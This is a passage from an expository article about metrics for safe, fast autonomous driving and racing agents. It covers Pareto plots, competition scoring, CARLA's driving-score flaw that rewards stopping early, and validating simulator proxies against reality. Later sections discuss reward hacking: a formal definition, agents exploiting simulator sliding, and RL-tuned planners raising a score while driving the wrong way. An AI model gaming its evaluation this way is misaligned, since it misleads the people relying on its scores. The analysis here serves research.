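| Follow the Gap (not a learned policy) | 9.8 | 84.0% | Yes |
| Distance along racing line | 9.9 | 98.3% | Yes |
| Distance along centreline | 10.0 | 95.8% | Yes |
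| Penalty for steering | 10.2 | 97.0% | Yes |
| No extra reward | 11.1 | 99.8% | Yes |

The agent rewarded for speed along the centreline dominates every other agent except the fastest. The fastest agent laps 0.6 seconds quicker but crashes 57 times in 1,000 laps, compared with about once for the centreline agent. A plot can show this trade-off, but not which of the two agents to choose.

Evans and colleagues call the reward for speed along the racing line the best candidate because it produced the fastest laps. The agent trained with it also had the lowest completion rate of their learned agents, so they prioritized speed over completion in reaching that conclusion.

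A plot is also only as good as the numbers in it. In their text, Evans and colleagues give the agent with the reward for distance along the centreline a completion rate of 99.9 percent, while their table lists 95.8. If the table has swapped the two centreline rates, four agents survive instead of two:

| Reward design | Average lap (s) | Laps completed if the rates are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Speed along racing line | 8.8 | 94.3% |
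| Speed along centreline | 9.4 | 95.8% |
| Distance along racing line | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Distance along centreline | 10.0 | 99.9% |

In this version, each safer agent is also slower, and no agent is an obvious compromise. Evans and colleagues also conclude that the agent with no extra reward crashed least, which fits neither version. That discrepancy matters less, because 99.8 and 99.9 percent differ by only one crash in 1,000 laps.

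### Safety first, with speed as the tie-breaker

A competition needs a ranking, which a plot does not provide. In Stage 1 of the 2022 Learn-to-Race challenge, Francis and colleagues ranked entries by segment success rate and used average speed only to break ties. An entry that completed every segment at 36.1 km/h therefore ranked above one that completed 90 percent at 78.9 km/h.

Speed still mattered because twelve single-camera entries had perfect success rates and only ten teams could advance to Stage 2. The tenth-fastest of these entries averaged 72.0 km/h. The two slower ones averaged 63.1 and 36.1 km/h and missed Stage 2, although they ranked above every entry that had failures.

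This rule depends on ties, which were common in Stage 1 because success rates were all multiples of 10 percent. If the organisers had ranked entries by a finer measure, such as seconds spent with a wheel off the track, two cars would rarely have tied and speed would hardly have counted. A team could then have gained a place by driving much more slowly to spend a hundredth of a second less off the track. Organisers using a fine-grained safety measure can set a threshold and treat every entry that meets it as tied on safety.

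In Stage 2, Francis and colleagues again ranked teams by success rate, but broke ties with a weighted sum of speed and infractions. For a team with average speed *vᵢ* and *nᵢ* infractions, the sum is

$$\frac{v_i}{\max_j v_j}+\max\left(1-\frac{n_i}{\operatorname{median}_j n_j},\ -1\right)$$

The speed term is 1 for the fastest team. The safety term is 1 for a team with no infractions, 0 for a team with the median number and −1 for a team with at least twice the median. If the median is two and the fastest team has two infractions, it scores 1 + 0 = 1. A team with no infractions that drives at 60 percent of the top speed scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and wins.

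The value of avoiding an infraction depends on how the other teams drove. Each infraction lowers a team's score as much as losing half the top speed would if the median is two infractions, but only as much as losing a tenth of it if the median is ten. Infractions beyond twice the median don't lower the score further, so with a median of two, a team with four infractions and a team with forty would receive the same safety term.

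The safety term is undefined if the median is zero. In the published Stage 2 results, five of the eight single-camera entries and three of the four multi-camera entries have no infractions, so the median is zero on both leaderboards. For a team with no infractions, the formula would divide zero by zero. The organisers may have used different counts, since the published ones include fractions such as 3.667 and look like averages.

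This problem does not affect the order at the top of the published results. Every team with a perfect success rate also had zero infractions, so any sensible fix would give them all the same safety term and rank them by speed. Dividing by a fixed number of infractions, announced in advance, would avoid division by zero and stop one team's driving from affecting how another team's infractions are scored.

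### Counting only safe successes

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, argue that average return and cost leave a reader unsure whether a little more cost is an acceptable price for a little more return. They propose a single number, the safe goal count. For a task with one cost and a budget *d*, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the agent reaches the goal in episode } i \ \text{ and }\ C_i\le d\big]$$

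Here *N* is the number of training episodes and *Cᵢ* is the cost of episode *i*. A passive agent never reaches the goal and a reckless one exceeds the budget, so both score zero. Every agent in Tetteh and Fleming's comparison would have scored zero, whatever its cost, on the race track where no policy reached a goal.

Girstl and colleagues tested the measure in simulated mazes of one to three rooms, where each step in a hazardous area counts as one unit against a safety budget of five. They trained each algorithm ten times. They also report the safe goal rate, the share of recent episodes that count as safe successes. In the one-room maze, two existing algorithms exceeded 80 percent by the end of training, while the researchers' own algorithm, SafeDSR, settled at about 70 percent. Only SafeDSR exceeded 60 percent in the two-room maze and 30 percent in the three-room maze. The researchers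 had tuned SafeDSR for the task but ran most of the others with default settings, so tuning may partly explain its lead in the larger mazes.

Many of the other algorithms failed in the two-room maze by getting stuck, some of them in corners after overreacting to the hazards. Others reached the goal but went through hazards on the way. The safe goal count is low in both cases, so Girstl and colleagues also report the plain goal count, which includes unsafe successes. An agent with a high goal count and a low safe goal count is reckless, while one with low counts on both rarely reaches the goal.

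Like a violation rate, the count does not measure how far each episode is above or below the budget. Girstl and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a few extreme episodes cannot dominate the result as they can with an average.

The count also favours short episodes. Suppose two agents train for 500,000 steps. The fast agent takes 50 steps per episode and succeeds safely in 70 percent of episodes, while the slow agent takes 100 steps and always succeeds safely. The fast agent finishes 10,000 episodes with 7,000 safe successes, and the slow agent finishes 5,000 episodes, all of them safe successes. The fast agent therefore has the higher count, but the slow agent has the higher safe goal rate. The count suits tasks where the agent should achieve as many safe successes as possible in a fixed time and failures do little harm. The rate is better for judging how far to trust the agent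 in its next episode.

### Multiplying progress by a penalty

The driving score in CARLA, the urban driving simulator, multiplies progress by a penalty for infractions. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, describe the version from the simulator's Leaderboard 2.0. For each route,

$$\text{driving score}=R\times\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed, *nⱼ* is the number of infractions of type *j*, and *pⱼ* is the penalty for one of them:

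| Infraction | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 0.80 |

A car that completes the route and hits one vehicle scores 60. If it also runs a red light, it scores 42. A parked car scores zero because it makes no progress, but the product does not lower the score for slow driving unless the rules add a separate penalty. Renz and colleagues say that most models drove very slowly under Leaderboard 1.0, which had no such penalty, because low speed makes it much easier to react to traffic. Leaderboard 2.0 introduced a penalty that multiplies the score by as little as 0.7 if the car fails to maintain a minimum speed.

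Some of the judgements behind the factors are debatable. For example, a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, while a car that drives perfectly for 45 percent of the route and then gets stuck scores 45.

### Why stopping early can raise the score

Suppose a car hits another vehicle once every 2 km on a 10 km route. To keep the calculation simple, spread the penalty evenly along the road, so that after *s* kilometres the penalty is 0.6 to the power *s*/2. The driving score is then

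$$D(s)=100\cdot\frac{s}{10}\cdot 0.6^{\,s/2}$$

The score stops rising where its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{1}{s}+\frac{\ln 0.6}{2}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{2}{-\ln 0.6}\approx 3.9\text{ km}$$

| Distance driven | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 7.7 |
| 2 km | 12.0 |
| 3.9 km | 14.4 |
| 6 km | 13.0 |
| 8 km | 10.4 |
| 10 km | 7.8 |

A car that stops before halfway therefore scores almost twice as much as one that drives equally well and finishes. Each extra kilometre multiplies the penalty by about 0.77, wherever it comes on the route, but the proportional gain in completion shrinks as the car advances. The second kilometre doubles the distance driven, while the ninth adds only an eighth.

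The problem remains if the collisions happen at random at the same average rate. The expected score then peaks at about 18 points at 5 km and falls to about 14 at the finish. The best stopping point does not depend on the length of the route. With the penalty spread evenly, a car with this collision rate gets its best score by finishing a 3 km route, but by stopping at 3.9 km on any route longer than that. The flaw therefore mainly affects long routes and cars that have many infractions.

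Renz and colleagues used this property when they submitted the base version of SimLingo to the official leaderboard. They made the car stop after a set distance and tried several settings:

| Stopping distance | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

The scores suggest that the best distance was above 1,800 m. Three submissions at each setting averaged 5.9 for 2,100 m and 5.8 for 2,400 m, with standard deviations of about 0.9, so the two are too close to separate. The table has no entry for a car that never stopped, so it does not show directly how much early stopping helped.

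The formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from stopping early. If the best distance was 2.1 km, the highest possible score on a route of length *L* would be 100 × 2.1/(*eL*), where *e* is about 2.718. The official test routes are secret, but CARLA's public validation routes average 12.4 km. On a route of that length, a car would get the maximum score of 6.2 by stopping about a sixth of the way along, which is close to the scores Renz and colleagues obtained. A car with the same infraction rate that completed the route would score about 0.3.

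### Repairing the driving score

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, credit Zimmerlin and colleagues with pointing out that the driving score can fall as a car completes more of the route at a constant infraction rate. Zimmerlin and colleagues also proposed an alternative that avoids this effect, the normalised driving score. Gerstenecker and colleagues use it for the long validation routes and keep the original score for benchmarks with shorter ones:

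| Driver | Normalised driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ (uses camera and lidar) | 4.9 | 68.5% |
| PlanT 2.0, without training data from the test town | 13.4 | 83.4% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 | 90.6% |
| Rule-based expert | 61.6 | 92.4% |

PlanT 2.0 and the expert both receive the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. They look almost equal on route completion alone, but the expert's score is more than twice as high, so most of the difference must come from infractions.

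Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) report in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that the leaderboard's organisers later introduced a new infraction formula, in Leaderboard 2.1, to remove the incentive for early stopping. They add that earlier results for SimLingo and TransFuser++ on one set of routes relied on the flawed formula. Driving scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, even though they have the same name.

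To remove the incentive, a formula must ensure that distance multiplied by the penalty never falls as the car continues at a constant infraction rate. A repeated factor of 0.6 eventually shrinks faster than distance grows. A penalty that meets the condition is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where *cⱼ* is the weight of an infraction of type *j*. With a weight of two thirds for hitting a vehicle, the first collision still multiplies the score by 0.6. The car that collides every 2 km would then score 17 points after 3.9 km and 23 at the end of the 10 km route, so it would gain by continuing.

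Even with a sound formula, one number can hide large changes in its parts. Koran and colleagues used the revised score to test whether a collision-warning signal would help TransFuser++. They tried two versions of the signal, one of which they had trained to pinpoint the moment of danger, and averaged three evaluations on validation routes totalling about 250 km:

| | No warning signal | Basic signal | Signal with precise timing |
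|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (km) | 97.9 | 89.9 | 104.3 |
| Collisions per km | 1.65 | 1.87 | 1.61 |
| Route completed | 39.3% | 36.2% | 41.9% |
| Infraction score | 0.182 | 0.187 | 0.217 |
| Driving score | 4.44 | 4.44 | 5.07 |

The basic signal left the driving score unchanged, although the car collided 14 percent more often per kilometre and covered less distance. The signal with precise timing raised the driving score by 14 percent, but collisions per kilometre fell by only 2 percent. A reader who saw only the driving score would have missed the increase in collisions with the basic signal and might have overestimated the reduction with the precisely timed one.

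The driving scores in this table are also well below the product of the average completion and the average infraction score, which would be 7.2 for the car without a signal. The leaderboard multiplies the two for each route and then averages the results. The driving score comes out lower because cars tend to have worse infraction scores on the routes where they get further, so a reader can't work it out from the two averages.

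### The price of a crash

Every rule that ranks agents puts a price on a crash, even if its designers never state one. The two undominated agents in Evans and colleagues' results table show how much the prices differ. The fast agent averages 8.8 seconds a lap and crashes on 5.7 percent of laps. The careful agent averages 9.4 seconds and crashes on 0.1 percent. If each crash costs *X* seconds, their average times per lap are equal when

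$$8.8+0.057X=9.4+0.001X\quad\Rightarrow\quad X\approx 10.7\text{ seconds}$$

The fast agent is the better choice if a crash costs less than this, and the careful agent is better if it costs more. The four ways of combining the numbers lead to different choices:

| Method | Implied price of a crash | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off plot | None, because the reader decides | Left open |
| Safety first | More than any gain in speed | Careful agent |
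| Number of safe laps in an hour | The time of one lap, about 9 seconds | Fast agent, by 386 laps to 383 |
| CARLA's original product | 35 percent of the score so far | Careful agent, by 99.97 points to 98.0 |

The count of safe laps depends on the assumptions that a crashed lap takes as long as a completed one and that the car restarts immediately. Each crash then loses the agent one lap, slightly less than the loss at which the two agents would tie, so the fast agent narrowly wins. Using the share of safe laps instead of the number would reverse the result, because lap time would no longer matter.

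CARLA's product gives no credit for the faster lap, since it rewards progress and its only speed penalty is for driving below a minimum speed. The penalty for a crash also shrinks as infractions accumulate. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 points, while the fifth lowers it by only 5, because the score is already low by then. The product therefore does little to discourage further crashes by a car with a bad record, although each one puts the people in the other vehicle at just as much risk.

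For a model car in a simulator, a penalty of about 10 seconds per crash may be reasonable, since someone only has to reset the car. A crash in a full-size race car can end the race, destroy the vehicle and injure people. The careful agent is the better choice under any penalty that reflects those consequences, so choosing by safe laps per hour would mean picking the wrong agent.

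## Checking a proxy against what it stands for

The choice between the fast and the careful agent assumes that completion rates in a simulator reflect safety on a real track. Testing such an assumption is called validating the proxy. Researchers need a measure of the target that does not come from the proxy, and a set of agents scored on both. A valid proxy ranks the agents in the same order as the target measure does.

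For episode completion, the independent measure could be the number of crashes over several thousand kilometres in a real car, perhaps a small-scale one. For average speed, it could be lap times in the same car. The set of agents should include some that are likely to get misleadingly high proxy scores, such as cars that stop on the track and cars trained to maximise the proxy. The agents' proxy scores also have to differ, because agents that all score 100 percent cannot be ranked.

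Researchers usually summarise the agreement between a proxy and what it stands for with a correlation coefficient. Spearman's coefficient compares two rank orders, and Pearson's measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Both are 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for no relationship and −1 for a complete reversal.

### The closest studies in racing

No published study seems to have validated average speed and episode completion in this way for racing agents. Researchers tend to assume the connection. For example, *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) says average lap speed "directly reflects" a car's racing capability. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Miniature Autonomous Car Racing* (2020) is more cautious. It judges models by completion rate and lap time on a simulated test track with altered lighting and textures, but says the best one is not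 guaranteed to do well in the real world.

The closest thing to a validation study is an experiment in *DeepRacer* (2019), which describes a platform for racing small-scale cars. The researchers saved six versions of a policy during training and tested them in simulation with random noise added to their actions, from several starting points and in both directions. They then drove each version on a physical replica of the track, three times in each direction. Versions that did consistently well in simulation also did well on the replica. But the versions were stages of one policy's training rather than independent agents, so later ones could be better on both measures simply because they had trained for longer.

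Completion also depended heavily on speed in the experiment. The main tests on the real track ran at about twice the simulated speed. At 0.5 m/s, even an early version trained without randomisation got round the track. A completion rate measured at one speed may therefore be a poor guide to safety at another.

*RoboRacer Arena* (2026) transferred two policies from simulation to a physical car. The policy with the faster best lap, 11.32 seconds against 12.16, was less consistent at completing repeated laps. This is the familiar trade-off between speed and safety on real hardware, but two policies are too few to validate a ranking. The test also excluded policies that completed no laps in simulation, so it couldn't show whether those would have failed on the real track too.

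Lap time can also hide problems that matter only on hardware. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) gives the example of a controller with a competitive lap time that steers aggressively and is occasionally very slow to compute its next action. In a simulator that waits for each action, the delay would not add to the lap time.

### Checking a safety critic against a known answer

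In very simple systems, researchers can calculate the target exactly. Chen and colleagues used two such systems to test rules for learning a safety critic, the function that scores how safe a state and action are.

The first system, the double integrator, is a particle on a line that has to stay between −1 and 1 and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit. A particle moving right at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so its position *x* is safe only if

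$$x+\frac{v^2}{2}\le 1$$

At *x* = 0.5, a particle moving at 0.8 needs 0.32 units to stop and is safe. A particle moving at 1.2 at the same position needs 0.72 units and can't avoid crossing the boundary.

The second system, Dubins' car, moves at constant speed and can only choose how sharply to turn. Its task is to reach a circle, so here the critic has to identify the states from which the car can get there.

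Chen and colleagues scored each critic by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe state gets a better score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. Suppose a critic gives three safe states scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unsafe states scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The safe state scores higher in five of the six safe-unsafe pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

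They compared three learning rules on the same randomly generated actions. The rule from an earlier method called SQRL estimates the discounted probability of a future failure:

$$Q(x,u)\leftarrow C(x)+\gamma\,\big(1-C(x)\big)\,Q(x',u')$$

Here *x* is the state, *u* the action, *x′* and *u′* the next state and action, and γ a discount factor. *C*(*x*) is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. The rule from a second method, the Conservative Safety Critic, adds a correction that deliberately overestimates the danger. The third rule, which Chen and colleagues used in their racing agent, comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a theory for working out which states a system can be kept safe from:

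$$Q(x,u)\leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,l(x)+\gamma\,\min\big\{l(x),\,Q(x',u')\big\}$$

The function *l*(*x*) is the distance to the boundary. As γ approaches 1, the score approaches the smallest distance that the agent will reach from then on.

The reachability rule's AUROC was close to 1 on both systems and varied little over five training runs. SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the double integrator but worse on Dubins' car, and the conservative rule did worse than SQRL's on both. Chen and colleagues tried several settings for the other two rules and reported the best results, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain their lower scores.

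A more serious problem is that the reachability rule received the distance to the boundary at every step, while the other rules learned only whether the agent had failed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that learning from distance sensors is more practical for a car than learning from crashes. The experiment therefore supports the combination of rule and distance information, but doesn't show how much each contributes. Training the reachability rule on a signal of +1 for safe and −1 for failed would help separate their effects.

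A high AUROC also doesn't mean a critic will intervene at the right time. If every safe state scored between 10 and 20 and every unsafe state between 5 and 9, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a controller that takes over when the score drops below 3 would never act. Chen and colleagues chose AUROC because SQRL's accuracy depended heavily on the cut-off. AUROC is a fair way to compare learning rules, but an agent on a track needs a cut-off.

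The choice of test states matters too. Chen and colleagues evaluated the critics on a regular grid, which includes many easy cases, such as a slow particle in the middle of the line. A racing car spends much of its time near the limit of what is safe, where errors are more likely. The test also described each state with two to three numbers and used a known best safety controller. The racing critic had to work from camera images and with a learned controller, so the test result doesn't validate it for racing.

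### Comparing rankings across tracks

When nobody can calculate the target, researchers can at least check whether a proxy ranks agents consistently in different settings. Francis and colleagues published a table of the eight single-camera teams that competed at both Thruxton and Las Vegas in the 2022 challenge, ranked on each track by segment success rate and then by speed. All eight had perfect success rates at Thruxton, so speed alone determines their order there.

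| Team | Thruxton speed (km/h) | Thruxton rank | Las Vegas success rate | Las Vegas speed (km/h) | Las Vegas rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner_Duvaud | 152.1 | 1 | 100% | 45.3 | 4 | 9 |
| lachlan_mares | 126.4 | 2 | 100% | 92.5 | 1 | 1 |
| xLab_UPenn | 115.7 | 3 | 0% | 31.1 | 8 | 25 |
| UniTeam | 105.4 | 4 | 100% | 73.2 | 3 | 1 |
| matthew_howe | 102.0 | 5 | 100% | 85.2 | 2 | 9 |
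| TCS_Autoscape | 96.0 | 6 | 10% | 4.5 | 7 | 1 |
| any_name | 80.8 | 7 | 100% | 30.4 | 5 | 4 |
| denis9 | 72.0 | 8 | 66.7% | 64.9 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 54. With *n* = 8 teams, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 54}{8\times 63}\approx 0.36$$

If the two rankings were unrelated, a coefficient at least this high would occur about one time in five. The estimate also depends heavily on xLab_UPenn, which went from a 100 percent success rate at Thruxton to zero at Las Vegas. Without that team, the coefficient is 0.64.

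The success rates are more informative than the coefficient. All eight teams had a perfect score at Thruxton, but only five completed every segment on the new track, Las Vegas. Caution at Thruxton did not separate the two groups either, because denis9 was the slowest of the eight there and still failed a third of the time at Las Vegas.

Several features of the challenge could have weakened the correlation. Only the top ten teams from Thruxton could advance, and a correlation is harder to detect among teams of similar ability. Two of those ten, including the second fastest, have no single-camera result for Las Vegas. The teams also revised their agents between the stages, so the coefficient compares teams rather than fixed policies. For instance, lachlan_mares chose a combination of methods for Las Vegas because it generalised well.

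Even a coefficient of 1 would not have validated the metrics, because both rankings use the same proxies and could share the same flaws. But a low coefficient is a warning, because if the rankings differ, at least one of them is not a ranking of general racing ability.

### From a simulator to a real robot

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) makes the kind of comparison that racing lacks. It covers indoor navigation, in which a robot has to reach a given point using its camera and position. The researchers scanned a real room of 6.5 by 10 metres to build a virtual copy, and tested nine trained agents in both. Each agent attempted five routes in each of three obstacle layouts, three times per route, for a total of 405 runs in simulation and 405 on the robot. The robot runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

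They measured the success rate and SPL, a score that also rewards short paths. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores, which they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. For success rate, it was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. As at Thruxton, the scores were too uniformly high to show which agents would fail elsewhere.

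For SPL the correlation was 0.60, and nine of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order on the robot. One agent scored 0.69 in simulation and 0.44 on the robot, while another scored 0.64 and 0.59.

One cause was a flaw in the simulator that let robots slide along walls they hit. The agents had learned to use this to cut corners, but the real robot stopped on contact. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and searched for the amount of movement noise that gave the best agreement between simulation and reality. The correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for SPL, and the number of swapped pairs fell from nine to five.

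The improved figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine agents and room. They tried 22 combinations of sliding and noise and reported the one with the highest correlation. Turning off sliding makes good physical sense, so the improvement is unlikely to be pure chance. But measuring how well the tuned simulator predicts would require new agents or a new room.

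Their results table also lists the nine agents' SPL in simulated scans of other buildings, which allows a partial check. Those scores correlate with the robot's scores in the lab at about 0.74 under the original settings, but only 0.24 under the tuned ones. The three agents trained with sliding account for much of the drop. They scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the robot in the lab, but between 0.32 and 0.36 in the simulated buildings with sliding turned off. These buildings are furnished and more cluttered than the lab, so the agents' reliance on sliding may have mattered more there. If so, the tuned simulator's scores for the buildings could be accurate, and the lab could be too easy a test. Testing this would require robot runs in cluttered buildings.

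A high correlation is useful even if the simulator's scores are wrong, because researchers mostly use simulators to choose between agents. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, warns about the opposite case, where agents do well in the real world on average but the correlation is low. A researcher who improves an agent in such a simulator can't tell whether the real robot will improve too.

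### Quick tests against full simulation

Driving researchers face a similar problem within simulation, because closed-loop tests are slow. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its plan, sees the result and plans again. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene, plans a few seconds of driving and can't respond to its own mistakes. Open-loop tests are much faster, so researchers want to know whether they rank planners the same way closed-loop tests do.

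In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared open-loop scores with closed-loop results for 83 planners. The oldest kind of open-loop score, the average distance between the planned path and the path a human drove, had almost no correlation with closed-loop results. A score based on collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.83. They then added a second stage, in which the planner also responds to artificial images of places near where its first plan would have taken it. This stage tests whether the planner can recover from small errors, and adding it raised the correlation to 0.89.

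The 83 planners come from only a few families, with many variants of each. Some are very crude and just continue the car's current motion. Any sensible metric will rank these below good planners, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Agreement will probably be weaker when a developer is choosing between two strong planners. Cao and colleagues also used the correlation for these planners to choose how to combine the two stages, so the 0.89 may be slightly too high, for the same reason as Kadian and colleagues' tuned figures.

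Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, looked at stronger systems. They collected published results for eight driving methods on both NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The components of the open-loop score differed greatly in how well they predicted the closed-loop driving score:

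| Open-loop component | Correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

The closed-loop driving score depends on progress and speed as well as safety, so comparing the collision measure with it does not show that the measure is a poor proxy for safety. One method, SafeDrive, ranked first on all three safety components but only fifth on driving score, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to its caution. Researchers would have to compare the collision measure with closed-loop collisions to validate it. The eight methods also scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, which makes them hard to tell apart on this measure.

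*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls scores like NAVSIM's "proxy evidence" and recommends supporting any claim with both a test on real recordings and a closed-loop test. Closed-loop simulation is itself a proxy for real driving, so a researcher who relies on the quick test depends on two links. If the first has a Pearson correlation of *r*₁ and the second *r*₂ for the same agents, the correlation between the quick test and real driving could be as low as

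$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If a quick score has a correlation of 0.89 with simulated driving, and simulated driving has a correlation of 0.89 with real driving, the correlation between the quick score and real driving could be as low as 0.58. If the second correlation is 0.60, as in Kadian and colleagues' untuned simulator, the minimum drops to 0.17. The true correlation is usually higher than the minimum, but this can't be assumed without testing the quick score directly against real driving.

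### Near misses and crashes

Crashes are rare, so traffic safety researchers also count near misses. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed its speed or direction. For a car following another in the same lane,

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{following}}-v_{\text{leading}}}$$

if the following car is faster. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of three seconds. An evaluator could count how often it falls below, say, 1.5 seconds.

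Near misses happen far more often than crashes, so a short test can produce enough of them to compare agents. But they are a good proxy only if agents with more near misses also crash more. A car that follows five metres behind another at the same speed has no finite time to collision, although it would probably crash if the leading car braked hard. A skilled driver, on the other hand, may often come close to a wall without much risk of hitting it.

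Researchers can check a near-miss measure against recorded crashes, for example by testing whether the junctions or drivers with the most near misses in one period have the most crashes in the next. Wang and colleagues instead compared time to collision with a simulator score that combines safety and progress, and found a correlation of 0.59. That figure depends heavily on one method, SafeDrive. Without it, the correlation among the other seven methods is about 0.79.

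Possible near-miss measures in racing include the counts of excessive rotation and sideways sliding in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*. Researchers could validate these counts fairly easily in simulation by testing whether agents with higher counts on completed laps also leave the track more often on other laps.

### When agents train on the proxy

All these methods measure how well a proxy works for a particular set of agents, but the proxy may not work for an agent trained to maximise it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned this problem into a formal definition of reward hacking.

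Their definition starts from a base policy, π₀, which represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. Let *R* be the true reward and *R̃* the proxy reward. *J*(π, *R*) is the average true reward that a policy π earns per step, with later steps counting for less. The proxy is *r*-correlated if, over the states and actions that the base policy visits,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

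where σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_0,R)$$

The first condition excludes proxies that were never reasonable. The second sets the threshold for failure at the point where the optimised agent does worse than ordinary behaviour, because the designer would then have been better off not optimising.

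This *r* measures correlation across moments within one policy's behaviour, while the robot and driving studies measure it across the average scores of different agents. A high correlation of one kind does not imply a high correlation of the other.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. One was the traffic simulation in which cars block an on-ramp to raise average speed, and others involved pandemic restrictions and insulin doses. In the fourth, a language model learned from a small model of human preferences, with a larger preference model standing in for the true reward. The fifth was a simple grid in which a robot waters tomatoes and can earn proxy reward by standing where all the tomatoes look watered. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in every case, and training on the proxy alone made the true reward worse in every case:

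| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The column "Proxy with penalty" shows their remedy, which penalises the agent for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. They measure the difference by the χ² divergence, which compares how much time the two policies spend in each state and action. Let Δ_true be the new policy's improvement over the base policy in true reward, and Δ_proxy its improvement in proxy reward, each counted in standard deviations under the base policy. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement:

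$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The square root is the part of the proxy's improvement that could be due to exploiting its errors. If *r* is 0.9 and the new policy confines itself to half of what the base policy does, keeping the same proportions within that half, then χ² is 1 and the proxy has to improve by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. If the policy confines itself to a tenth of the base policy's behaviour, χ² is 9 and the proxy has to improve by more than 1.3 standard deviations. If the policy does something that the base policy never does, the theorem gives no guarantee, however high *r* is.

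Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but they usually apply it to the choice of action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is too weak for long tasks, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to very different glucose levels. Penalising only actions did not improve on the base policy in the insulin or pandemic task.

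The penalty recovered about 85 percent of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. Designers can't choose a strength this way if they can't measure the true reward. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires *r*, and estimating *r* means measuring the true reward at least for the base policy. The penalty therefore complements validation and can't replace it.

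Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found related problems in driving systems. They compared versions trained to imitate human driving with versions then trained further by reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards based on the NAVSIM score. Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's score from 0.863 to 0.905. But the system drove in the correct direction less often, which the score does not measure, and its planned paths became more than three times as jittery.

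A test on 42 matched pairs of paths confirmed the first blind spot. The wrong-way paths went an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, but the average difference in score within a pair was only 0.00002.

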